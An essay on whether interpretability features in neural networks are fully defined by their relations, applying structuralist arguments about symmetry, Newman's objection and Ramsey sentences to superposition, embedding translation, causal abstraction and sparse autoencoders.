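A property doesn't become a relation just because we can compare it with something else. An iron bar could be hot without being compared with boiling water, but a vector on its own can't point in one direction instead of another. This answers the objection that the conclusion is too easy because any property would count as a relation once we allow relations to enough things. The objection is stronger when applied to the axes themselves. In a printout, the first axis is a column of numbers, but the physical parts of the computer behind that column presumably do have properties of their own.

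### Hardware

If anything about a stored feature is intrinsic, it is probably the electric charge in the memory cells that hold its entries. Moving the model to another kind of memory changes these physical states, and so does rotating the model on the same chip, because rotation changes nearly every stored number. In the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a model rotated in this way performed almost exactly as before, despite the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

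A person could still identify the bridge feature with one arrangement of charge in one machine. It would then have intrinsic properties, as any physical object does, but every copy of the model would have a different bridge feature. Interpretability researchers don't count features this way. When they publish a feature's number and entries, they expect other people to find the same feature in their own copies of the model.

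## Whether relations alone pick out one feature

A laboratory that publishes a feature's number and vector entries assumes that its readers have the same network with the same axes. Someone with a rotated copy or a different model would need a description that doesn't depend on numbering or axes, such as the feature's angles to other features. This description doesn't always identify which feature the laboratory means, because several features of one network can have exactly the same relations. If a feature is nothing beyond its relations, the description should always be enough.

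### Five features in a pentagon

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to see how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, the input *x* is a list of five numbers, one for each of five features. Each number is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector *h* with only two entries and then reconstructs it:

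$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The five columns of *W* are the directions of the five features, and *b* is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighting all five features equally.

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. But when any of the five features are active, only one is active about nine times out of ten, so errors that arise only when two are active together add little to the network's loss. The five directions form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Each feature has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two.

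Suppose for simplicity that every direction has norm 1, every bias is zero, and the features are numbered in order around the pentagon. The input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) then gives readings of (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output is (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309), which matches the input except for two false readings of 0.309. The trained network reduces these with slightly negative biases and makes its directions a little longer to compensate.

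Each of the five features has the same norm and the same set of cosines with the other four, so their geometric profiles match. Feature 1's neighbours are 2 and 5 while feature 2's are 1 and 3, but those numbers are only labels. If we replace them with variables, as in a Ramsey sentence, every true statement about feature 1's angles is also true of the other four.

An *automorphism* of a structure is a rearrangement of its members that leaves every relation between them unchanged. The pentagon has ten automorphisms, which are the rotations by 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees and the reflections across the five lines that run from a corner to the middle of the opposite side. For any two corners, some automorphism takes one to the other, so no corner differs geometrically from the rest. The features still differ, because feature 1 responds to the first number in the list and feature 2 to the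 second.

The angles can also vary between networks that do the same job. If we count rotations and reflections as the same arrangement, five features can be arranged around a pentagon in 120 ÷ 10 = 12 ways. The features are interchangeable in the training data, so nothing favours one arrangement over another. Features 1 and 2 might have a cosine of 0.309 in one network and −0.809 in the next, yet both would reconstruct the list equally well.

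### The two square roots of minus one

Philosophers of mathematics have argued about a very similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, the core idea of structuralism is that mathematical theories characterise abstract structures and don't refer to more concrete objects. On some versions, a number is just its place in a structure.

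The trouble comes from numbers such as *i*, whose square is −1. Since −*i* has the same square, every correct calculation stays correct if the two are swapped everywhere. For example, (2 + 3*i*)(1 + *i*) = −1 + 5*i*, and after the swap, (2 − 3*i*)(1 − *i*) = −1 − 5*i*, which is also correct. As Schwarz notes, a complete structural description of *i* is therefore also a complete description of −*i*. If a number is only its place in the structure, *i* and −*i* seem to be the same number. But then *i* + *i* would equal *i* + (−*i*), which is 0, so *i* would be 0, and the square of 0 is not −1.

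Wigglesworth (2018) credits this objection mainly to John Burgess, Geoffrey Hellman and Jukka Keränen, who raised it between 1999 and 2001 against Stewart Shapiro's version of structuralism. The objection also applies to many other structures. For example, every point in the Euclidean plane has the same relations as every other point, so the plane would have only one point.

Shapiro replies in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism* that mathematical objects don't need a distinguishing description. He suggests that "*i*" works like a parameter in a proof. A mathematician who writes "let *i* be a square root of −1" has chosen one of the two roots without giving any way to tell which. Somebody who calls one corner of an unlabelled pentagon "feature 1" does the same.

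Other philosophers have looked for a relation that at least shows there are two things, not one. Sheng (2022) gives the definition they use, on which a relation *weakly discerns* two things if each stands in it to the other and neither stands in it to itself. "Adds up to zero with" weakly discerns *i* and −*i*, because their sum is zero but neither gives zero when added to itself.

Leitgeb and Ladyman (2007), in *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, argue that some objects fail even this test. Their example is a mathematical graph, which is a set of nodes with lines between some of them. If a graph has two nodes joined by a line, "is joined to" weakly discerns them. Without the line, no relation in the graph does, but graph theorists still count two nodes. Such cases are not rare, since 11 of the 156 possible unlabelled graphs with six nodes have at least two nodes without lines.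 Leitgeb and Ladyman conclude that the difference between the nodes is part of the graph's structure, just as its lines are.

Tim Button had objected that it is unclear how anyone could know such a bare fact of difference, and that objects of this kind are suspicious. Leitgeb and Ladyman answer that people can know about this graph as they know about any other, for example by starting with a one-node graph and adding a node. They also trust mathematicians' practice more than metaphysicians' suspicions. Rafael De Clercq later argued that the example depends on a controversial view of what graphs are. Duguid (2016), in *Graph Theory and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, rejected De Clercq's attempt to distinguish the nodes through relations between graphs. Sheng defends the attempt with the relation "has more lines in some graph than", which seems to require that the same node can belong to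 more than one graph.

The view that features are only positions doesn't depend on this dispute. Two different directions have a cosine below 1 with each other, while each has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the relation "has a cosine below 1 with" weakly discerns them. Someone who thinks features are nothing beyond their relations can therefore say the pentagon contains five features.

A researcher who knew only the geometry of the pentagon could count the features but couldn't tell which of the five directions responds to the first number in the list. Leitgeb and Ladyman say that swapping two indistinguishable nodes gives the same graph, so there is no fact about which node is which for anyone to be ignorant of. This seems right for the pentagon as a geometrical figure, but in the network only one of the directions responds to that first number.

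### When the causal profile separates features

A researcher can easily solve this problem using the causal profile, by giving the network the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and seeing which direction the activation takes. But this works because she already knows which number is first in the list. If she knew the inputs only through their relations to one another, she would have the same problem again.

To see why, let *P* move every number in a list one place along, with the last number going to the front, and let *R* turn the pentagon by 72 degrees. Moving the inputs along has the same effect on the hidden vector as turning it:

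$$WPx = RWx$$

The five biases are equal in the symmetric case, so if we write *f* for the whole network, it follows that

$$f(Px) = P f(x)$$

Reshuffling the input and then running the network gives the same result as running it and then reshuffling the output. French wanted to write an equation of the same form, with particles in place of inputs. The training data doesn't break the symmetry, because all five input numbers have the same statistics. Every relation among the features, inputs, outputs and data therefore stays the same when we reshuffle them all in the same way.

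A causal profile can fail to distinguish two features if some reshuffling of inputs and outputs matches the reshuffling of the features. This is unlikely in a language model, because its inputs are strings of text that researchers can recognise without looking inside the network, and swapping "bridge" and "castle" throughout the world's text would greatly change its statistics.

Duplicates are different, because researchers can't tell them apart by causal profile even if they know all the inputs. Suppose that in the small two-unit network, text about the bridge produces activations of (5, 5), both weights to the word "bridge" are 1, and everything else going into and out of the two units is the same. The score for the word is 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10, and changing either activation by a given amount has the same effect. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the same causal profile, and only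 the order of the columns in a printout distinguishes them.

Two directions with the same causal role are awkward for a causal structuralist, who holds that a property is its causal role and so seems forced to count them as one bridge feature. Leitgeb and Ladyman could say that there are two features and that their difference is part of the network's structure. However, nobody studying the network would lose anything by not knowing which was which. Engineers can also easily avoid exact duplicates by starting training from random weights, since two units with identical weights receive identical adjustments and stay identical.

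Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, discuss a related problem about computers. Suppose a component produces a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the component computes AND, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, the same component computes OR. The structure doesn't determine which function the component computes. Doherty had argued earlier that structuralists about computation might have to treat the digits 0 and 1 as identical. In the 2022 paper, she and Dewhurst think structuralists can avoid this conclusion with an idea from the mathematician David Hilbert.

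An engineer with a voltmeter can tell high voltage from low without knowing which digit each voltage stands for. Similarly, a causal profile with recognisable inputs can distinguish one feature from another and still leave open what the features represent.

### Symmetry in large dictionaries

The pentagon is symmetric because Elhage and colleagues made the five features alike. When they made feature 1 active more often, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it active less often, the others moved closer. Those four still have matching statistics, so the distorted pentagon presumably keeps one reflection symmetry, across the line through feature 1. If so, the geometry picks out feature 1 but does not distinguish its two neighbours from each other, or the two features opposite it from each other.

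When feature 1 is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changes abruptly. The norm of feature 1 drops to zero, and the other four features form two pairs of opposite directions. These four directions form a square, which has eight automorphisms.

Having more features doesn't remove the symmetry by itself. Elhage and colleagues also studied networks with 400 equally frequent features and 30 dimensions. For each feature, they calculated what fraction of a dimension it takes up:

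$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the feature's vector and *Ŵ*ᵢ is that vector rescaled to length 1. For a pentagon of vectors with norm 1, the value is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or 2/5. The values in the larger networks clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which belong to opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. These shapes lie at right angles to one another, so we can swap two of the same kind without changing the relations among the vectors. Leitgeb and Ladyman describe a graph with two identical, separate parts that can be swapped in the same way. If opposite pairs filled all 30 dimensions, we could reverse any pair and swap any two pairs, which gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ automorphisms.

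Real networks are probably much less symmetric. Elhage and colleagues think the neat figures may be partly peculiar to their small networks, and that features in real ones will vary in frequency and importance and will often occur together. They found that features that occur together tend to lie at right angles, or side by side if there isn't enough room, while features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. The angles between features therefore depend partly on which ones occur together in the training data, and these patterns in text are unlikely to be exactly symmetric.

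An exact automorphism also requires many coincidences. We can always swap two directions of norm 1, because the angle between them stays the same. With three, we can swap A and B only if C makes exactly the same angle with both. In the dictionary that contains the Golden Gate Bridge feature, swapping two directions would require each of the other 33,554,430 to make the same angle with both. More complicated reshufflings need similar coincidences, and training from random weights is very unlikely to produce them. Graphs also tend to become less symmetric as they grow. Only 8 of the 156 graphs with six nodes have no symmetry, but the proportion without symmetry approaches 100% as the number of nodes increases.

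A large dictionary therefore almost certainly has no exact symmetries, and each feature has a place in the pattern that no other feature shares. Leitgeb and Ladyman mention Randall Dipert, who thinks the whole world must be asymmetric in this way because different things must have different relations, but they see no reason why it must. Carnap also allowed that the world might contain two places that no scientific method could distinguish. The asymmetry among features can simply result from how people use language and how engineers train networks, without a philosophical principle that requires it.

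Even if a feature has a unique set of relations, they are of little practical use for identifying it when another feature's relations are almost the same. Suppose that A and B have a cosine of 0.50, A and C have 0.31, and B and C have 0.30. These three features have no exact symmetry, but if the cosines in a second network differ by up to 0.02, we could not tell A from B by their angles. Most directions in a large activation space are nearly at right angles, so a great many features may be this hard to tell apart. Whether relations pick out a feature across networks depends on whether its relations differ from those of other features by more than they vary between networks.

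### Matching texts by shape alone

Experiments on text embeddings come close to testing this. A text embedding is a single vector that a model produces for a whole text, usually to help a search engine find texts with similar meanings. Different models produce unrelated vectors for the same text. To match two models' vectors by relations alone, a researcher would have to use only how the vectors in each set are arranged relative to one another, without knowing of any text that appears in both sets.

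*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with a method called vec2vec. The method draws on earlier work that aligned word embeddings from different languages, including *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau and colleagues, 2018). According to Jha and colleagues, those earlier methods typically relied on the two languages having overlapping vocabularies, whereas vec2vec translates embeddings of whole texts and needs no overlap.

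Vec2vec is a neural network that translates vectors from one model's space to another's by way of a shared space. Its training uses no examples of correct translations. Instead, a second network learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and vec2vec learns to make the two indistinguishable. Training also penalises vec2vec if a vector translated to the other space and back doesn't return to its starting point, or if translation disturbs the pairwise relations between vectors.

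Jha and colleagues used five models with between 109 million and 278 million parameters. For each pair of models, they trained vec2vec on a million short passages per model, all from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both sets. They then translated the embeddings of new texts and checked how often the nearest vector in the other space belonged to the same text. Three of the models derive from BERT, and matching between pairs of these works almost perfectly without translation. The first three rows of this table therefore cover only pairs derived from different networks.

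| Test | Texts to choose from | Correct text came first |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the same collection | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| New passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The results in the first row are far better than random guessing, which would be right about 0.01% of the time. They show that the shape of a set of embeddings can contain enough information to match each vector to its text. CLIP, the model in the last row, also learned from images, and vec2vec failed almost completely on some pairs that included it.

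Jha and colleagues also tried standard matching methods, including one that searches for the pairing under which the distances within one set best fit the distances within the other. They made the task easier by giving these methods vectors for the same 8,192 texts in both spaces. But for models derived from different networks, the best method almost never ranked the correct text first, and the correct text's average rank was between about 2,700 and 3,900, compared with about 4,100 for guessing. Vec2vec also did badly with little data. When Jha and colleagues reduced the number of embeddings from one of the models to 10,000, vec2vec ranked the correct text first only 1% of the time, compared with 81% for 50,000 embeddings and 92% for a million. The correspondence may also be recoverable from a small set, though none of these methods recovered it.

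The pairwise relations were essential to vec2vec's success. Without the penalty for disturbing them, the rate for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero. But removing any other major part of the method, or not tuning its settings carefully, had a similar effect. The training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. We would expect this if the two shapes could fit together in several nearly correct ways, but this kind of training is often unstable for other reasons.

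Jha and colleagues take their results as evidence for their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It states that networks trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data converge on a common space, and that a method can learn to translate between them without matched examples. The experiments support this for a few fairly small text models, with vec2vec trained on passages from a single collection. The results on medical records and CLIP show that the common shape can be too imprecise to identify individual texts. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same problem with linear transformations instead of vec2vec's more complicated translator.

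### From texts to features

Matching texts differs from matching features. The vector for a whole text combines many features. Every text has a correct counterpart in the other space because both models can process it, but a feature may have none, because the second model might not represent the same thing or its dictionary might divide the feature into several.

If the translation between two models were a matrix *A*, it would turn features into candidate features automatically. Applied to the decomposition of an activation vector, it gives

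$$Ah = Ab + \sum_i z_i\,(A d_i) + Ae$$

so the direction *d*ᵢ in the first model would correspond to *Ad*ᵢ in the second, whether or not the second model's dictionary contained that direction. Vec2vec's translator isn't linear, so one direction in the first space may correspond to different directions in different parts of the second.

The translations are also only approximate. Between two of the models, Granite and GTR, the average cosine between a translated vector and its target was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees, yet the correct passage ranked first 99% of the time. This is possible because an error in a random direction hardly moves a vector towards any particular wrong answer. From GTR to another model, E5, the average cosine was about the same for Wikipedia passages (0.83) and medical records (0.82), but the correct text ranked first 84% of the time for the passages and only 1%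 for the records. Medical records probably resemble one another much more closely than passages on unrelated topics do, and the errors may not be random. Features might have the same problem. The bridge feature has close neighbours, such as the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and a translated vector could land near the bridge feature but closer to one of these.

A few known matches make the task much easier. *Relative representations*, a method that Luca Moschella and co-workers developed, describes each vector by its cosines with a set of *anchors*, which are examples that both networks have processed:

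$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x,a_1),\ \ldots,\ \cos(x,a_k)\big)$$

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a space changes none of these numbers. To see how much anchors contribute in the pentagon, suppose we can already recognise features 1 and 2 and use them as anchors.

| Feature | Cosine with feature 1 | Cosine with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
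| 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

With feature 1 as the only anchor, features 2 and 5 have the same description, and so do features 3 and 4. Adding the second anchor gives all five features different descriptions, so the two known matches rule out every automorphism except the one that leaves every feature in place.

Anchors can't make up for a difference in the relations themselves. If a second network has the five features in another of the 12 possible orders, some cosines will differ, and the table will give wrong matches. Jha and colleagues point out that existing methods of connecting different networks through their similarities all need some paired data, and that reducing the amount is difficult.

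Researchers can also match features without using angles, by running two models on the same texts and pairing features that are active at the same points. If a feature in one model has strengths of 0, 5, 0 and 2 on four texts, it matches a feature in the other model with strengths of 0, 10, 0 and 4 better than one with strengths of 3, 0, 1 and 0. Elhage and colleagues mention that researchers have found neurons that respond to the same properties of the input in many different networks. Such matches show that the causal profile can identify a feature across networks, but they don't show that the geometric profile can, because every text that both models process serves as a paired example.

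A test of the geometric profile would have to match two dictionaries by their angles alone and only then check the result against the activating texts. If nobody knew what activated the features in either model, even a perfect match would show only which direction in one corresponds to which direction in the other, not that any of them had to do with a bridge. By contrast, Jha and colleagues can use a translated embedding to learn about an unknown document because they can feed their own texts into the second model and see which vectors come out.

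## Newman's objection that structure alone says almost nothing

Even a perfect match between two feature dictionaries would not show which relation it preserved. Bertrand Russell thought people were permanently in this position with the physical world, because they could know the pattern its relations make but not the relations themselves. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. Any collection with enough things in it has any given pattern under some relation.

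### Four features and four objects

Suppose four features of norm 1 lie in a plane, at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.5, and all other pairs have negative cosines. If we call two features close when their cosine is above 0.3, the features form a chain in which 1 is close to 2, 2 is close to 3, 3 is close to 4, and no other pairs are close.

Take a cup, a key, a lamp and a pen. Let *R* hold only between the cup and the key, the key and the lamp, and the lamp and the pen. English has no word for *R*, but in set theory a relation is just a set of pairs, so *R* exists. The four objects form the same chain under *R* as the features do under closeness.

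If we say only that some relation arranges four things in a chain, we have therefore said only that there are four things. The claim would be true of the features even if they were all at right angles to each other, because we could still list the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 and call that list a relation. Four things can be arranged in a chain in 12 ways, so 12 different relations among the features have this pattern, and closeness is one of them.

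Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a general proof. Suppose a set *U* has relations *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, and *V* is any set with at least as many members. Pair each member *u* of *U* with a different member *r*(*u*) of *V*, and define new relations on *V* by copying the old ones across:

$$R_i' = \{(r(u_1),\ldots,r(u_n)) : (u_1,\ldots,u_n)\in R_i\}$$

Each new relation then holds between members of *V* exactly when the old one holds between their partners. We could pair each feature in the dictionary that contains the Golden Gate Bridge feature with one of 33,554,432 grains of sand. If we define the "sand cosine" of two grains as the cosine of the features paired with them, the sand has the same table of numbers as the dictionary.

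### Russell's choice

Russell could have answered that he meant real relations, not invented ones like *R*. Newman considered this reply, and called a relation fictitious if all we can say about it is which things it holds between. But if we know only the patterns of physical relations, as Russell claimed, we can't tell a real relation from a fictitious one with the same pattern. Newman also considered limiting the claim to important relations, but he thought this would work only if importance were one of the basic qualities of the world, which he found absurd.

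Naming the things a relation holds between doesn't help identify it, because all 12 chains are relations among the same four features. Even a full list of pairs may not settle which relation someone means. Votsis imagines painting a line between every two people in a group who know each other. "Is acquainted with" and "is joined by a line to" then hold between the same pairs, but they are different relations.

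Russell could have named the relation he meant, such as "causes", which would have made his claim informative but also shown that he knew more than structure. Newman concluded that Russell's view was either trivial or false, and Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong to say people know only structure. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for theories that define an experience, such as seeing red, only by its relations to other experiences.

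Votsis defends Russell's original view. Arithmetic shows that 133 plus 123 is 256, but someone who counts piles of 133 and 123 stones and gets 256 in total has still learned something about the stones. Similarly, set theory guarantees that some relation among things has a given pattern, but scientists who discover the pattern through observation have still learned something.

This seems right about what scientists learn, but it doesn't show that they learn only a pattern. A researcher who measures the angles between four features and finds a chain has learned something, because the angles could have been different. She has learned that *closeness* forms a chain. If she reports only that some relation forms a chain, she leaves out everything she had to measure.

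### Ramsey sentences that are too easily true

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985 and extended it to Ramsey sentences, which replace a theory's theoretical terms with variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that the Ramsey sentence of a consistent theory must be true if the theory's observable consequences are true and the world contains the right number of things. Set theory supplies the relations that the sentence says exist. Someone who keeps only a theory's Ramsey sentence therefore keeps only its observable predictions and a claim about how many things there are.

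For example, suppose a chatbot's user can observe only prompts and replies, and a researcher theorizes that the model detects the topic of a prompt, recalls facts about it and then chooses words. If we replace "detects", "recalls" and every other term for the inside of the model with variables, the resulting sentence is also true of a giant table that lists a reply for every prompt, provided the table has enough parts. The table doesn't detect or recall anything, but some relations among its parts have the required pattern.

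John Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but they think this is enough for a kind of realism. Empirical content would not be enough for interpretability researchers, who want to distinguish between networks that produce the same replies in different ways.

### Keeping some terms or some relations

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi proposed two ways to save the Ramsey sentence in 2006. The first is to replace fewer terms. A word such as "extended" applies to tables, which people can see, and to molecules, which they can't. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, the Ramsey sentence is true only if the unobservable things are extended, and no theorem of set theory can guarantee that.

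Demopoulos replied in 2011 that the new sentence will still be true as long as the original theory is satisfied, so all it adds to the theory's observational content is how many things there are. This reply is convincing if we may reinterpret "extended" when we apply it to unobservable things, which Melia and Saatsi wanted to rule out. The first proposal works well for features. The relation "has a cosine above 0.3 with" means the same for features as for arrows on a page, and four features at right angles to one another do not form a chain under it.

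Their second proposal is to restrict the variables to natural or causally significant properties and relations. A natural relation reflects some real similarity or connection, while *R* is just a list of pairs. Demopoulos answered that theories also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural, and that a theory in its original form means something whether or not anyone believes in natural relations.

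Closeness between features illustrates Demopoulos's first point. Nothing in a network marks a cosine of 0.3 as special, so using it as the cutoff for "close" makes closeness partly a researcher's invention. Learning that four features form a chain by this definition is still informative. Melia and Saatsi could reply that closeness is defined through the cosine, which is more natural. But the cosine depends on a way of measuring length, and in some parts of a network the outputs do not determine which one to use.

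James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that Newman's objection does not apply to ontic structural realism, because they don't think a relation is only a set of pairs. Their view would exclude *R*, but it requires a distinction between real relations and arbitrary lists of pairs. In *The Structure, the Whole Structure, and Nothing but the Structure?*, Psillos argues that people can know more than structure. The distinction supports him, because *R* and closeness make the same pattern, and someone who knows which of them is real therefore knows more than the pattern.

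### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interpretability researchers have run into a similar problem. They use a method called *causal abstraction* to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. One common test uses texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. A good language model continues with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name.

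If the network follows this algorithm, some part of its activations should play the same role as the variable. Researchers look for an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They take those numbers from a run where the first person is the giver, insert them into a run where the second person is, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. The algorithm predicts that the network will now output "Kristi". Researchers score the match by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

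Most researchers use only linear maps, although nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if any invertible map is allowed. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite, as texts can.
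2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network already gives the right answers.

The second condition means that the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input, however the network itself reached its answer. The third condition ensures that, after a swap, the map can yield an activation that leads to the output the algorithm would give.

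A small example shows why linear maps are more limited. Suppose text about bridges produces the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and text about castles produces (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The strengths along a direction (*a*, *b*) are *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b* for bridges, and *a* − *b* and −*a* + *b* for castles. Both pairs average zero, so no direction has higher strengths for all the bridge texts than for all the castle texts. But if we multiply the two entries of each activation, we get 1 for every bridge text and −1 for every castle text.

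Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and nonlinear maps that were small neural networks. On the task with two names, the maps reached 100% accuracy even for untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end.

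In another experiment, small networks had to decide whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, equal or unequal. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy even before the networks were trained. In trained networks, linear maps worked less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. The linear results alone would suggest that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in earlier layers. However, for an algorithm whose variable was an exact copy of the first vector, every kind of map stayed at about 50% accuracy. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this case.

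As in Newman's objection, a claim of the form "some map makes the network match this algorithm" is almost guaranteed to be true. But the theorem needs five conditions, while Newman needed only enough things. The swaps also change the network's output, whereas moving the key does nothing to the lamp. And the maps had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training.

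This last result suggests that we can separate arbitrary relations from better ones by checking whether they extend to new cases. *R* is a list of pairs, so it doesn't determine whether a spoon would be related to the cup. Closeness can be extended to a fifth feature by measuring its angles. Similarly, a map that works for new names has probably captured something about the network beyond the examples used to train the map. Sutter and colleagues think generalisation should play a crucial role in such research. But generalisation is another standard for choosing among relations, and someone who knew only the patterns couldn't apply it.

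Researchers had a similar debate about *probes*, small models that learn to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which a probe has to learn labels randomly assigned to words. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech but also 95% on random labels, the first score would be weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Researchers proposed several other ways to balance a probe's power against its accuracy but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled the question.

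Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Their linear maps were orthogonal, so they preserved every angle and length. Choosing linear maps is like choosing natural relations in reply to Newman, because it means deciding in advance that only some ways of describing the activations count.

### Features in random networks

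Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether sparse autoencoders would also find features in networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on several versions of it:

- the ordinary trained model
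- the model as it was before training
- two versions with random weights, whose average and spread matched those of the trained weights (one version kept the trained vectors for individual tokens)
- a control, which was the trained model with every token's vector replaced by fresh random noise each time the token appeared

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each dictionary. They had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of what activated each feature. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it predicted from the explanation alone whether the marked tokens activated the feature.

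Trained and random models had similar scores, and both did much better than the control. The same was broadly true of standard measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

But the features themselves differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random models most features continued to respond to one token or a few. For example, a feature in the twentieth layer of a random model responded to the token "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", while a feature in the eighth layer of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Some features in trained models responded to many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted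 their activity well.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve. Multiplying a weighted sum of directions by a matrix, even a random one, changes the directions but not the strengths, as in a linear translation between two models. If the word "small" had its own direction in the input, it generally has one in the output too. They also found signs in small experiments that random networks may make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

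This result is less like Newman's objection than the alignment-map result is. Newman's relations exist among any things at all, but the control shows that not all activations yield good scores. The features in random models reflect real regularities in text, so the scores are informative, but they don't show whether a feature is due to learning.

The paper's first title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, and the current version states that autoencoders may still find things in trained models that random ones lack. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether autoencoders do better than random baselines.

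Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model describe itself as the bridge, which is stronger evidence for the feature than a good score for its label. A random model might have a feature that responds to the token "Golden", but clamping that feature could only turn one meaningless output into another. A feature's effects can therefore help show whether it is part of what a network has learned, in cases where the inputs that activate it cannot.

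### Whether inner products and causes are enough

Newman's objection has little force against researchers who can inspect a network, because they make claims about particular relations, not just that *some* relation has a pattern. They compute specific inner products, change specific activations and observe the effects, so the claim that four features form a chain of closeness could turn out to be false. The sand cosine, a relation defined on grains of sand, matches every number in the dictionary, but moving a grain doesn't change any model's output.

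But knowing that the relation is an inner product, or that one event causes another, is more than knowing a pattern. On Votsis's definition it is knowledge of nature, so the answer to Newman brings back something non-structural.

Researchers know which relations a feature stands in as well as the pattern those relations make, but this extra knowledge doesn't require giving the feature an intrinsic property. Someone can still believe that a feature is nothing beyond its relations, as long as these are particular relations such as cosines and causal effects. Newman's objection also doesn't apply to milder versions of epistemic structural realism, because they allow that people can know the relations themselves and not just the patterns they make.

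At least one term in a structural description has to keep its meaning to avoid Newman's objection. For example, we could describe the inner product, without naming it, as whatever relation later parts of the network use. If we also replace "use" with a variable, the objection returns, because some relation will have the pattern that "use" requires. A causal term seems the best one to keep, since researchers can test causal claims by changing activations.

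Even so, a causal term may not be enough by itself. The short Ramsey sentence about the bridge feature is true if text about the bridge raises some property that in turn raises the probability of the words "Golden Gate". Suppose we keep the ordinary meaning of "raises" but allow any property. Take a model that often writes "Golden Gate" after text about the bridge, and in which different texts always produce different activations. One of its properties is being in one of the states that text about the bridge produces. Such text puts the model in one of those states, and putting it there makes "Golden Gate" more likely, so the Ramsey sentence is true even if the model has no bridge feature. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that much more detailed claims can be true in the same trivial way.

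To say more, researchers have to restrict which properties count, usually to strengths along directions. One reason is that most components of a language model, apart from normalisation, begin by taking inner products of the activation with their weights, so they can compute a strength along a direction in one step. A network would need further steps to tell bridges from castles in the example above. However, networks do take further steps, and Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle, which no single direction captures. The way networks are built therefore gives researchers a reason to prefer simple properties, but it doesn't determine exactly which properties should count.

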